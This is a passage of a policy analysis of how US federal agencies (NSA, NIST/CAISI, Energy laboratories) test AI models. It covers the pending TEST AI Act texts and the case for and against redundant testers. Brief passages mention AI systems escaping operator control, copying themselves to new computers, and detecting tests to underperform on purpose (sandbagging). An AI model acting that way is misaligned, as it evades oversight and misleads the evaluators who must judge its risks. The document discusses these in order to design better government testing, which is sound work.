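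A defender of the NSA's role could reply that if an assessor took 10 of the 30 days, the government would lose a third of its time to find flaws and warn the people at risk. The Federation concedes that assessors would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centers already have contracts with the Defense Department. But those contracts pay for other work, and few people can grade an advanced hacking test. Each extra organization that holds the test questions or the model is also another place where a spy could steal them. The Congressional Research Service has warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

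The centers may also be less independent than they look. They have no stake in the developers' success, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA itself sponsors the center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their assessors could be willing to contradict a developer but hesitate to contradict the NSA.

I think these replies are stronger objections to checking every model than to checking the benchmark. Assessors could examine the questions, the scoring and the threshold before a model arrives, and again when the NSA changes them. This would take none of the 30 days, and the assessors would not need access to any unreleased model. It would still cost money and carry some risk of leaks, but the assessors' staff already work with secrets.

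Tillipman would go further and take the decision away from the NSA. Under her plan, the Commerce Department's center would publish the general standard, accredited assessors would run tests under it, and the NSA would supply the secret threat information in a classified annex. Companies could then see what the label means, which matters if agencies start to favor models that have been through the process when buying AI. But the threshold may depend on the annex. A public standard could describe the kinds of ability that count without revealing how much of each crosses the threshold.

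The Federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners. This is easier to accept, since attackers would gain little from knowing the rules on which utilities or banks may receive a model early.

### Risks other than hacking

The main limit of the case for the NSA is that the order covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that is mediocre at hacking but can guide an amateur through producing a dangerous virus would stay below the NSA's threshold. Its developer would have no reason under the order to offer 30 days of access or to choose trusted partners with the government.

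The Commerce Department's center could still test that model under its own voluntary agreements, because biological and chemical risks are part of its mission. Tests that need classified information are harder to assign to an agency, because Biden's 2024 memorandum put no single agency in charge of them and may no longer be in force.

No agency is clearly responsible for testing for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Biden's memorandum assigned the AI Safety Institute the unclassified tests of models acting on their own. The institute's successor could read its mission, which stresses "demonstrable risks", broadly enough to include these tests, but nobody has clearly told it to. A model would probably have to break into other computers to escape its operators, so the NSA's tests of whether it can do that would help a little,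 though they don't measure whether it would try.

Supporters can answer that the order took nothing away from the center, which can now focus on the risks the NSA does not cover. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who directs the Atlantic Council's technology programs, worries that companies will not know which agency to work with on each issue.

The limit also makes it hard to extend the case for the NSA from hacking to other risks. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, accepts that the intelligence agencies have deep cybersecurity expertise and should take part in testing. But he argues that they should not be in charge of it, because biological and chemical weapons are not the NSA's specialty and no single agency has all the expertise. Trump could sign another order with a threshold for biological risk, but he would first have to decide who sets it, and the NSA would be an odd choice.

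## The case for joining several agencies by statute

Each agency that might lead the testing needs something that another agency has. NIST has few people with clearances, the Energy Department's physicists know little about consumer harm, and the NSA does not specialize in biology. Some members of Congress therefore want to keep several agencies testing and require them by law to work together.

The Office of Senator Luján (2023) argued in a summary of such a bill that joint testbeds run by NIST and the Energy Department would build "strong government capacity for testing, evaluation, and oversight". Senator Dick Durbin said the testbeds would let the government safely explore the limits of AI, work out what oversight is needed and guard against misuse (Vote Smart, *Durbin Joins Colleagues To Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Improve AI Testing*, 2023).

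The sponsors also want the arrangement to last. The Office of Senator Durbin (2025) said the bill would "codify the ongoing collaboration" between NIST and the Energy Department, which since 2024 has been based on a memorandum of understanding, with no statute. Presidential orders can be short-lived. Biden's order to the department to build testbeds for weapons risks lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it.

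### What the law already requires

In August 2022, Congress added a subsection to the NIST Act that lets NIST's director set up testbeds to support trustworthy AI, including ones that examine why a system might fail or how someone might attack it. The subsection does not mention people who use a working system to do harm, but its wording is probably broad enough to let the director test for that too.

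The director is to coordinate with companies and universities as well as other agencies. The subsection does not name the Energy Department, although another part of the same section of the Code names it as a partner on NIST's risk framework.

Congress has allowed for testbeds in another provision of the U.S. Code, which lets federally funded AI research institutes spend their grants on them, including ones designed for a single industry.

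The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 also created a body to coordinate federal AI work. Section 5103, now in the U.S. Code, tells the president's science adviser to establish or designate an interagency committee. The adviser chairs it together with a representative of Commerce, Energy or the National Science Foundation, a post that rotates every year. Other agencies take part if their heads and the adviser agree. The committee must:

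- coordinate federal AI research, development and demonstration, along with education and training;
- write a strategic plan by January 1, 2023, and update it at least every three years;
- propose a coordinated AI budget to the White House budget office each year;
- report the agencies' AI spending to 15 congressional committees within 90 days of the president's budget request.

The White House gave this job to its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, created in 2018. In May 2023, almost five months after the deadline, the committee published an updated plan for AI research. One of the plan's nine strategies was to measure and evaluate AI systems, partly by making more testbeds available. The White House has also published the agencies' AI research spending in supplements to the president's budget. In April 2025 the Trump administration asked the public for ideas for a new plan. Under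 the three-year rule, an update was due by May 2026.

These documents show that the agencies can agree on research priorities. They provide much less evidence about whether the committee could coordinate tests, because Congress did not clearly give it that task. A testbed might count as "demonstration", but testing a company's unreleased model for hacking ability is hard to describe as research or training. The committee can propose a budget, but it cannot move money or make an agency lend a computer or hand over a result.

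The law also gives the committee a support office in the White House. Under the U.S. Code, this office is the point of contact on federal AI activities for agencies, companies and universities. The Commerce Department's center is industry's point of contact for testing, so a company could be unsure which office to contact. The initiative ends on January 1, 2031, according to the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*.

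### Three versions of the TEST AI Act

Luján and four colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023) on October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI. The bill would have rewritten the testbed subsection to require NIST's director to establish testbeds. In July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a different version that replaced this permanent duty with a pilot program. The committee published that version in December as the U.S. Senate's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2024), and it lapsed a few weeks later when the Congress ended.

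The current version, the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025), would also create a pilot, but a narrower one, to assess whether testbeds are a good way to develop measurement standards for the AI systems that federal agencies use.

| Provision | 2023 text | 2024 committee text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Permanent duty | Pilot program | Pilot program |
| Lead | NIST's director, coordinating with Energy and the head of the interagency committee | NIST's director and the Energy Secretary jointly | NIST's director, coordinating with Energy |
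| Main subject | Trustworthy AI, including misuse and attacks | Security of systems that agencies use or may use | Measurement standards for systems that agencies use |
| Commerce–Energy memorandum | Required, no deadline | Required, no deadline | Required within 180 days |
| Access to the laboratories | As necessary, for NIST and other agencies | As necessary, for NIST | As necessary "and as determined by the Secretary of Energy", for NIST and other agencies |
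| Classified testbed | If necessary | If necessary | Not mentioned |
| Clause against duplication | None | None | None |
| Reports to Congress | None | Within three years of the start, then yearly | One, after the first demonstration |
| End date | None | Seven years after enactment | None |

The biggest change is what the testers would look for. The 2023 text called for yearly assessments of how people might misuse AI, particularly to spread weapons of mass destruction. The 2025 text lists eight subjects for standards: reliability, performance, capability, interpretability (how well people can understand why a system does what it does), security, privacy, bias in data, and the limits within which a system is fit for use. A standard for "capability" could cover dangerous abilities, but the bill does not require it to.

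The narrower scope makes testing easier because an agency that buys an AI system can require access for testers in the contract, whereas nobody has to show NIST an unreleased model. Standards written for agencies could also be useful elsewhere, since agencies use some of the most advanced commercial models. The Office of Senator Risch (2025) said the bill would lay the groundwork for broader national evaluation standards.

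The 2025 text sets out the work in this order:

1. The secretaries of Commerce and Energy sign the memorandum within 180 days of enactment.
2. Within another 90 days, the Commerce Secretary sets up a working group of at most ten people from the two departments, companies and universities. Citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran cannot serve on it.
3. Within another year, the group writes a strategy for measurement standards, which the Commerce Department publishes.
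4. Within two years of enactment, NIST's director develops testbeds that follow the strategy.
5. Within 180 days of completing the first demonstration and the standards that go with it, the director reports to Congress.

If everyone takes the full time allowed, the strategy arrives on day 635, about three months before the testbeds are due on day 730. NIST could start early or adapt a testbed it already runs, but it could not build a new classified facility in time.

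The two secretaries would have to reassess their memorandum within two years of the pilot's start, and every two years after that. This is sensible, since nobody can predict that far ahead how much computing a test will need. But the bill links the memorandum to a duty to coordinate "required by paragraph (2)", and that paragraph now contains something else. The reference seems to be left over from the 2023 text. The intended meaning is clear enough, and a later draft could easily fix the error.

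Neither the 2023 text nor the 2025 text mentions the Commerce Department's testing center. Whether deliberate or not, the omission was useful, because the Commerce Secretary has since changed the center's name and mission, and the duty on NIST's director would have stayed the same.

### Sponsors and prospects

Luján introduced the 2025 bill with Durbin, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Jim Risch of Idaho and Peter Welch of Vermont. All except Welch lead the Senate National Labs Caucus and represent states with National Laboratories. Those four have a local interest in sending the laboratories more work, although the bill puts NIST in charge.

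Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on emerging technology, supports the bill. Its president, Brad Carson, complained that people were deploying AI in "high-stakes environments without independent oversight", MeriTalk reported.

The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *TEST AI Act of 2025*, and the bill tracker PolicyRisk's *TEST AI Act of 2025* showed no further progress in July. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

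Joint testbeds have a better chance of becoming law as part of a larger bill. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, from Todd Young, Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper, would have the head of NIST and the Energy Secretary establish a joint testbed program within a year. The *Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, contains a nearly identical program.

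These programs cover much of what the TEST AI Act dropped. They would prioritize security tests, including tests for autonomous hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with classified testbeds at the National Laboratories if necessary. Companies could volunteer their models for testing.

The House version has stalled along with the rest of the draft. In June the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's separate bill for the Commerce center and a series of smaller AI bills, but Roll Call did not list the joint testbed program among them. If Congress passes only the separate bills, it will make the center permanent without requiring the laboratories to help it.

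Congress can also cause overlap. The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) describes four bills on AI evaluation that the Senate Commerce Committee approved on July 31, 2024, including the TEST AI Act and an earlier Future of AI Innovation Act. One bill directed NIST to write voluntary guidelines for evaluating AI systems, and another directed Commerce to issue testing standards that some developers would have to meet. If all four had become law, NIST would have needed a plan to reconcile the instructions in them.

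### Which failures the clauses would prevent

The table lists six kinds of coordination failure that come up in the case for joint testing, along with the clause that might prevent each one. "Larger bills" means the joint testbed programs in the Senate's 2026 bill and in the House draft.

| Failure | Hypothetical example | TEST AI Act of 2025 | Larger bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies build the same testbed twice | NIST and a laboratory each simulate a hospital's network | **No direct clause**, though NIST must work with Energy on its testbeds | A duty to use existing solutions where practicable; the House draft also forbids duplication |
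| Nobody is responsible for a risk | Each agency assumes another is testing whether a model can copy itself to new computers | **No clause** | Lists of risks, assigned to the two leads together |
| Scores cannot be compared | One agency gives a model one attempt at each task, another gives it ten | A published strategy for measurement standards | Reproducible tests and common standards |
| Agencies ask a developer repeatedly for access | A company arranges four security reviews for one model | **No clause** | **No clause** limits requests, though companies can volunteer for a joint test |
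| Agencies do not share results | A laboratory finds a flaw, and a department buys the system anyway | Experts from government, industry and universities review results, but **no clause** requires sending them to other agencies | The leads may share combined, anonymous results |
| An agency cannot borrow computers | A tester has the questions but nowhere secure to run the model | A memorandum on access, as the Energy Secretary determines | Access under an agreement, normally for payment |

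The TEST AI Act would help most with comparing test scores, the main subject of its 2025 text. A published standard could specify the test conditions and how testers report uncertainty. The bill does not require agencies to follow NIST's standards, so they would remain voluntary unless another law or a White House policy required them.

Sharing results is hard because companies want to keep their information confidential. Under the Senate's 2026 bill, only the company and NIST could see content that the company had marked as confidential. Read literally, this would exclude the Energy Department, even though the department would run the program jointly with NIST and might own the computer that holds the model. The House draft solves most of this problem by giving access to the program's personnel instead. In both versions the restriction covers what a company provides, so testers could argue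 that they may share a score they produced themselves.

The U.S. House of Representatives draft raises a different problem by directing the Commerce Secretary to ensure "no duplication" of the work of the National Laboratories or of companies in relevant industries. An independent test often repeats a developer's own test to check it. Under GAO's definition, this would not necessarily be duplication, since the developer's test serves the developer and the government's serves the public. But the draft does not adopt that definition, so a company that disliked being tested could use this requirement to object.

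None of these texts assigns each risk to a single agency. Biden's 2024 memorandum did this for nuclear risks and hacking, so such a provision is not hard to write. Congress could list the main risks and name one agency for each, with a default agency for any risk not on the list. The default matters most, because drafters cannot foresee every new AI ability.

Congress could also reduce repeated requests by requiring agencies to ask for models through one office, with an exception for emergencies. The security agencies might resist this, since a request can reveal what they are worried about. The TEST AI Act's sponsors may have left out this requirement to avoid a dispute with those agencies, or because the act deals with systems that agencies already use.

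### A lead, money, deadlines and disputes

A named lead can decide when the partners disagree. Under the 2025 text, NIST's director could choose the design of a test after hearing the Energy Department's objections. The 2024 text and the larger bills have joint leads, which gives Energy more reason to take part because it cannot be overruled on work its own staff will do. But joint leads can also block each other. If NIST wants to publish a biology test and Energy considers it too dangerous, neither can settle the matter.

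Funding affects whether a laboratory lends its best people, and the 2025 text authorizes none. That text stands alone, whereas the 2023 text would have been part of NIST's main AI section, which had its own funding authorization through fiscal 2025. The Congressional Budget Office did not estimate what the 2024 version would cost to carry out.

If a laboratory charged $400,000 a year for each scientist's time, equipment and overhead, ten scientists would cost $4 million a year. Congress gave the Commerce center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Without new money, NIST would have to cut something else or ask the laboratory to absorb the cost.

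The House draft deals with this by requiring payment unless the Commerce Secretary waives it. It also says that its testbed provisions do not let the Secretary use the Energy Department's money. These clauses are hard to reconcile, because a laboratory that works without payment still has to pay its staff, mostly from the Energy Department's budget.

A deadline gives Congress a date on which to ask questions. The 2025 text gives the secretaries 180 days to sign the memorandum, which improves on the earlier versions, but it sets no consequence for missing the deadline. Congress could withhold part of both departments' administrative budgets until they submit the memorandum. It could also write default terms for access that apply until the departments agree on better ones, which would give the reluctant side a reason to negotiate.

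The deadline for the report is even weaker, because it runs from the completion of the first demonstration and standards. If NIST never finishes them, the report is never due. The 2024 text avoided this problem because its deadline ran from the start of the pilot. The House draft would require a progress report within a year of enactment, listing the agreements, schedules, expected results and sums involved. That list would make it easy to spot a vague memorandum with no work behind it.

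An end date makes Congress reconsider the arrangement. The 2024 text and both larger bills set it at seven years, which is long enough to build and use a classified testbed. The 2025 text has no end date, which is odd for a pilot program but suits the sponsors' aim of making the cooperation permanent.

Someone has to settle disputes between agencies over scarce resources. Suppose NIST asks for six weeks on a classified computer that Los Alamos needs for its nuclear weapons work. The 2023 text provided for access "as may be necessary" without specifying who decides what is necessary, so the Commerce and Energy secretaries would probably have had to take the dispute to the White House. The 2025 text lets the Energy Secretary decide. This protects the nuclear work, but it also lets the Energy Department refuse a reasonable request because it is inconvenient.

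Congress could instead name an outside official, such as the president's science adviser or the budget director, to decide within 30 days. The Energy Secretary could keep a veto where nuclear secrets or the weapons program were at stake. That would be a better compromise than the current wording, though the Energy Department would probably oppose it.

### More meetings or more authority

Critics of such mandates say that they add meetings without adding authority. The government already has the interagency committee, the TRAINS Taskforce and the Super Intelligence Force, and the AI Action Plan recommends meetings on evaluation at least twice a year. The TEST AI Act would add a working group that can only give advice. Many of the same experts would have to attend its meetings, which would leave them less time for testing.

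The critics can also point out that the agencies already have most of the powers they need. NIST can set up testbeds, the Energy Department can accept other agencies' money for joint AI research, and the two departments have already signed a memorandum without an act of Congress. On this view, agencies that want to cooperate can do so without the bill, which would only lead reluctant agencies to sign a meaningless agreement.

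Supporters answer that under a statutory duty, a laboratory would have to explain why it refused to help. At present, a NIST official who wants a laboratory's help has to ask for it as a favor. Under a mandate, the laboratory would be refusing something Congress had ordered, and a senator could ask its department why. A duty can also help a willing laboratory director, who could cite the law when asked why scientists are testing a chatbot instead of designing a reactor. How well this works in practice has to be judged from the evidence on earlier mandates.

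The critics seem to be right about the access clause in the 2025 text. If the Energy Secretary determines how much access is necessary, the department can comply while providing very little access, and the bill does not require it to report its reasons. The clause on standards is stronger because the working group would have to publish a strategy by a set date, and outsiders could judge it.

The bill also joins only two departments. The NSA has no seat in its working group, and the joint testbed programs in the larger bills give the NSA no duties either. The classified hacking tests under Executive Order 14409 would therefore continue separately, even if NIST and Energy cooperated perfectly. Congress could add the NSA, but the intelligence and armed services committees would then want a say in a bill that has not yet cleared the Commerce Committee.

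## The case for keeping some overlap

Most plans for organizing federal AI tests treat repeated work as a drawback, and the House draft would order the Commerce Secretary to avoid it. Since the late 1960s, some political scientists and lawyers have argued that governments should sometimes deliberately fund repeated work. They wrote about bus lines, spies and banks, but the argument applies to any task in which a mistake, such as failing to find a dangerous ability in an AI model, does serious damage and is hard to notice.

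### Redundancy as insurance

*Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the political scientist Martin Landau, defends redundancy in both aircraft and government. Landau was once on a plane that developed a rudder problem. The pilot later told him that it had been less serious than it seemed, because other features of the aircraft could make up for the rudder. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". A government agency can fail because of a budget cut, a poor director or a wrong theory, but the public may not suffer if another agency can do the work.

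Different equipment helped the pilot land, so the story is closer to what GAO calls overlap than to duplication. A second AI tester likewise need not duplicate the first.

The case for overlap depends on how serious a failure would be. Cars have both seat belts and airbags, and a large jet can usually land safely after one engine fails. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), a survey of theories about how legislatures assign work, points out that hardly anyone hires two companies to collect the same garbage on the same day. If one company misses some garbage, the city can have it collected the next day. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so there is a stronger case for having more than one agency test it.

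Gersen, who had written about overlapping jurisdiction in 2007, adds that sharing a field also gives two agencies a reason to build expertise, because Congress can reward the better one with money, staff or wider authority. Congress might even leave it unclear who is in charge, so that agencies compete to learn enough to claim the job.

That theory offers some hope for risks that no agency is clearly required to test for, such as loss of control. But it works only if agencies want more jurisdiction, and Gersen finds the evidence on that mixed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, once argued in court that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases. An agency may prefer not to be responsible for a risk if people could later blame it.

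### Evidence from transit and intelligence

Jonathan Bendor looked for evidence in three urban areas. His 1980 report, *Redundancy in Public Transit*, found that the San Francisco Bay Area's separate bus and rail agencies were more reliable together than either was alone. The buses had two long strikes, and the trains had mechanical faults and labor disputes, but trouble at one agency did not stop the other.

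In Washington, D.C., one agency ran both buses and trains. It did better than Bendor expected, largely because its engineers had chosen a conservative design. But its top managers seemed to see finishing the rail system as their mission, and they neglected the aging buses for several years. Bendor found no clear evidence that the merger itself saved money, although cutting bus routes that ran alongside the rail lines saved several million dollars a year.

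In Minneapolis–St. Paul, two regional agencies promoted rival transit plans. The rivalry gave the state legislature a real choice and time to think about it, and no participant had foreseen the final design. The rivalry also made the planning too personal.

Three case studies cannot separate the effects of organization from those of engineering or local politics. The Washington case is still a useful warning about having a single AI tester. If the White House cares most about hacking, a merged agency could let its chemistry tests decline as the buses did.

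The San Francisco result is harder to apply. Commuters can see that the trains have stopped and take a bus, but nobody can see that a tester has missed something. A backup tester therefore has to work on every important model instead of stepping in only after a failure, which makes backup testing much more expensive than the comparison with spare parts suggests.

Intelligence work is more like AI testing in this respect, since a missed threat may stay hidden until it does harm. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, many people wanted to centralize the intelligence agencies. O'Connell (2006), in *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence*, warned that unifying agencies can destroy safeguards and end useful competition among the agencies and among the congressional committees that oversee them.

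James Clapper took a similar view in 2010, when the Senate was considering him for director of national intelligence. "One man's duplication is another man's competitive analysis," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Clapper and the Sprawling Intelligence Bureaucracy*, but he conceded that the agencies' databases and access to data needed streamlining. Similarly, one office could arrange access to an AI model and keep the secure copy, and several agencies could test it there. The developer would avoid repeated security reviews, and the government would still get more than one judgment.

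### Two testers, in numbers

A hypothetical example shows how much a second judgment could help. Suppose CAISI and a National Laboratory both test models for the same dangerous ability. Each misses it in 20% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless models.

If their errors are independent, meaning that one tester's mistake says nothing about the other's, both miss the ability in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always err together, the formula is:

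p² + correlation × p(1 − p) = 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12

Here p is the 20% chance that one tester misses the ability. Both testers now miss it 12% of the time, so when CAISI misses it, the laboratory has a 60% chance of missing it too.

Adding a second tester raises the false alarm rate if either tester can flag a model. A harmless model then passes only when both clear it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the joint false alarm rate is 19%. Officials could instead require both testers to agree before flagging a model, which would nearly eliminate false alarms but miss more dangerous models than a single tester would.

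| Who can sound the alarm | Errors | Dangerous ability missed | False alarm on a harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tester working alone | Not applicable | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two testers | Independent | 4% | 19% |
| Either of two testers | Correlation of 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| Only both together | Independent | 36% | 1% |
| Only both together | Correlation of 0.5 | 28% | 5.5% |

The rule for combining results matters at least as much as the number of testers, so a law that gives two agencies the same test should also say what happens when they disagree.

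The value of a second tester also depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose 5 models in 100 are dangerous. On average, one tester finds 4 of them and raises 9.5 false alarms. A second, independent tester finds another 0.8 and adds about 8.6 false alarms, or roughly 11 for each extra dangerous model. With a correlation of 0.5, the second tester adds only half as many of each, but its staff cost the same.

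Eleven false alarms may be acceptable for the sake of catching a model that could help someone make a nerve agent, if each alarm leads only to another week of tests. But if each false alarm delays a product for months, developers will soon stop volunteering their models.

### What makes errors independent

Separate agencies can still make the same mistakes. This is less likely if they use different tests and staff and have different access to the model. For example, if CAISI uses written questions and a laboratory runs a hands-on trial, a badly worded question will mislead only CAISI.

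Overlapping tests are less useful when agencies share benchmarks. If both use the same 500 questions and none covers a new kind of attack, both will miss it. They can also miss the same problems if both get only the version of the model with safeguards, or if both run out of time in the same 30 days. A model that detects tests and performs below its ability could also lead both agencies to underestimate it.

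Staff may be the hardest part to separate. Agencies already share specialists through the TRAINS Taskforce. If the same virologists write the questions for two agencies, the two tests will probably have the same gaps.

Common standards can therefore lead agencies to make the same errors, a drawback that supporters of these standards seldom mention. The agencies could reduce this risk by standardizing how they report tests while each writing its own questions.

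Overseers could check how independent the agencies' errors are. A developer could train a harmless but unusual skill into some models, and officials could record which agencies found it. A precise estimate would take many trials. In 20 trials with the miss rates above, both agencies would miss the skill about once if their errors were independent and two or three times if the correlation were 0.5, a difference that chance could easily hide. The trials would be better at identifying an agency that finds almost nothing.

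### How a second tester can reduce effort

The arithmetic so far assumes that adding a tester does not change how hard the first one works. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) drops that assumption. In its model, a political leader decides how many agents to assign to a task, and the agents, whose goals may differ from the leader's, choose their own policies or levels of effort.

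A simpler example than Ting's shows why effort can fall. Suppose careful work cuts a tester's miss rate from 40% to 20%. If the tester works alone, being careful raises the government's chance of finding the ability by 20 percentage points. If another careful tester is already at work and their errors are independent, the extra care matters only in the 20% of cases the other tester misses, so it adds only 4 points. Careful work is equally tedious in both cases, but it adds only one-fifth as much when there is a second tester.

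If both testers respond by working carelessly, both miss the ability 16% of the time. That is hardly better than the 20% for one careful tester, and it takes about twice the staff. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss it 28% of the time, so paying for a second tester would have made the government less safe.

According to Gersen's summary, Ting found that redundancy helps most when the agents' aims are far from the leader's. When their aims are close to the leader's, each agent relies on the other's work, and the results can be worse than with a single agent. Over repeated rounds, the threat of closure can make even an agency whose aims differ from the leader's do what the leader wants.

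This suggests adding a second AI tester where the main one has a conflict of interest, as the Energy Department and the NSA might. A second tester is less useful where the main one wants exactly what Congress wants.

Shared work also makes it easier to shift blame. Gersen notes that politicians often see only the joint result, so they cannot tell which agency failed. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) presents an economic model in which team members who are held jointly responsible can come to rely on each other's efforts to protect their reputations. In the model, naming one person responsible can solve this problem.

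This is a good argument for naming a lead, but not necessarily for having only one tester. The lead could answer for the overall assessment, and Congress could still see each agency's result separately, in a classified briefing if necessary. The lead should not be able to leave out a result that contradicts its own, since it would have a strong reason to do so.

### Developers choosing the easier tester

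Overlap can also let companies play agencies against each other to get the weakest rules, which lawyers call regulatory arbitrage. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) cites accounts of the 2008 financial crisis in which banks went to sympathetic regulators to counter a more aggressive one.

The effect on AI tests could be large. Suppose a strict tester misses a dangerous ability 10% of the time and a lenient one misses it 40% of the time. If a developer wants a clean result and can choose its tester, it will go to the lenient one, and the government will miss the ability 40% of the time. If both must test every model and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time.

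Even two equally good testers can cause problems if the developer sees both results and shows officials only the more favorable one. With the 20% miss rate used earlier, at least one of the two will clear a dangerous model 36% of the time. The table shows the same figure for a rule that both testers must agree a model is dangerous, because one favorable result is enough to clear the model in either case.

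One remedy is more overlap. Camacho and Glicksman (2019) argue in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* that after the financial crisis Congress overlooked the option of giving regulators more overlapping authority, so that a bank could not choose to answer only to the weakest. They say this might have worked better than loose coordination. On this view, the danger comes from a company's power to pick one agency and exclude the others.

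Federal AI testing is voluntary, so a company can also decline it. Requiring two tests would not help if it led developers to opt out. A milder rule would let a company start with any agency but require that agency to report the test and its results to the others.

For now, developers have limited reason to shop for a lenient tester, because no model has to pass a federal test before release. This would change if agencies started to prefer tested models when buying AI. Good results would then help developers sell to the government, giving them more reason to look for an easy test.

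### What the second test costs

In *Rethinking Regulatory Fragmentation* (2025), Joseph Kalmenovitz, Michelle Lowry and Ekaterina Volkova used the full text of the Federal Register to measure how often several agencies oversee the same issue. They found that this overlap raises companies' costs and lowers their productivity, profitability and growth. It also discourages new firms from entering an industry and makes small firms more likely to leave. Inconsistencies between agencies caused more of the harm than redundant rules did.

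These results concern regulation, so they are only loosely relevant to voluntary tests, but they do suggest where to look for savings. A developer might tolerate two teams asking different questions, but two contradictory sets of security rules could make cooperation impossible. Large companies can assign staff to each agency, but a company with 30 employees may have nobody to spare.

The government's main cost is probably people. If officials split a team of ten specialists into two teams of five to create a second tester, both teams may do worse work. If the miss rate doubles from 20% to 40%, the two teams together would miss 16% of problems even if their errors were independent. That is the same rate as with two careless testers, and only slightly better than the original team's 20%. Redundancy makes more sense when the second agency already has its own experts, as the NSA and the National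 Laboratories do, or when Congress pays for new ones.

These costs rule out testing everything twice. A reasonable policy would reserve second tests for a few severe risks, or for models whose first result is close to the level that would cause concern.

### Coordination in place of merger

Jody Freeman of Harvard and Jim Rossi, then at Florida State University, accept that agencies will often share a field and ask how to make that work. Such sharing is very common. According to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, an article on how agencies make policy together, the average law gives authority to almost three executive agencies.

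Freeman and Rossi dislike the word "redundancy" because it covers very different situations. They distinguish four, each calling for a different response. Their examples below come from other fields, and the last column applies the categories to AI.

| Kind of shared authority | Freeman and Rossi's example | Closest case in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies have essentially the same function | The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law | CAISSI and the NSA both test hacking ability |
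| Agencies have related but distinct parts of one system | Two agencies set safety standards for different foods | Energy tests for nuclear risks and CAISSI for chemical ones |
| Agencies with different missions depend on each other | Border police work on land that conservation agencies manage | The NSA may want to keep a software flaw secret that the Treasury's clearinghouse wants to fix |
| Every agency must approve | Several agencies approve a power line on federal land | None, since no tester can block a release |

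Freeman and Rossi find merging agencies appealing in some cases of plain waste, but they give three reasons to doubt it as a general solution. Congressional committees, agencies and interest groups defend existing arrangements, so mergers are rare. A president cannot carry out a large reorganization without Congress. And a merger may only move the problem inside the new agency. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed parts of more than 40 agencies, yet disputes over drug investigations continued, and GAO found that these disputes could lead to duplicate work and even endanger officers.

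Freeman and Rossi's best example of coordination is a joint rule on cars by the EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The two agencies formed joint technical teams, pooled data and examined each other's methods of estimating costs and benefits. The highway agency revised parts of its model using the EPA's research, but each agency kept its own model. Freeman had worked in the White House on several of the policies the article describes, so she was not a neutral observer, though she and Rossi relied on public documents.

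Some functions should stay separate. One federal agency writes workplace safety standards and inspects employers, and a separate commission hears employers' challenges, to keep the judging impartial. For the same reason, a developer that disputes a test result should be able to appeal to someone who did not write the test.

Even when agencies coordinate, someone must still choose how much to combine. Biber (2012), responding to Freeman and Rossi in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls decisions by multiple agencies a fundamental problem because there will always be questions about whether to combine decisions or divide them.

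For the joint car rule, the two agencies used common inputs to reduce differences between their estimates, which is reasonable when carmakers need one consistent rule. Two agencies testing AI with common inputs would also disagree less often, but partly because they would make the same mistakes. Freeman and Rossi admit that staff who work closely together may become less willing to challenge each other.

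CAISI and a laboratory could share access to the model and agree on how to report their scores, then write and run their tests separately. Each would record its results before seeing the other's. If one found a danger that the other had missed, they could use the remaining time to find out why.

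## Whether the trouble is duplication or shortage

People who want a single lead agency tend to assume that agencies already repeat each other's work, which they consider wasteful. Others think there is too little testing of any kind and that nobody measures some of the risks. The public evidence favors the second view, although classified tests could conceal a good deal of repetition.

### What auditors have found

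Neither GAO nor any inspector general seems to have published an audit of AI testbeds or of whether agencies run the same tests on the same models. The closest audits cover AI rules, AI purchases and related kinds of testing.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published that September, reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents from the White House budget office. It counted 94 current government-wide AI requirements and ten groups that oversee or advise on federal AI work. GAO set out only to describe the requirements and groups, not to judge whether they overlapped, so the count of ten does not by itself show that Washington has too many AI committees. The counts also do not measure duplicated testing, because many of the requirements concern how agencies buy and use AI, and a committee can write a strategy without testing any AI.

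GAO also reports to Congress every year on duplication across the government. The *2026 Annual Report* (2026) contains 97 new recommendations to agencies and suggestions to Congress in 38 areas, 17 of which involve fragmentation, overlap or duplication. In one, 13 agencies fight consumer scams without a common strategy or shared data on how widespread scams are. None of the new areas that GAO highlights is about AI testing. This is only weak evidence that AI testing is free of duplication, because the report draws on past audits and would leave out any problem GAO had not audited.

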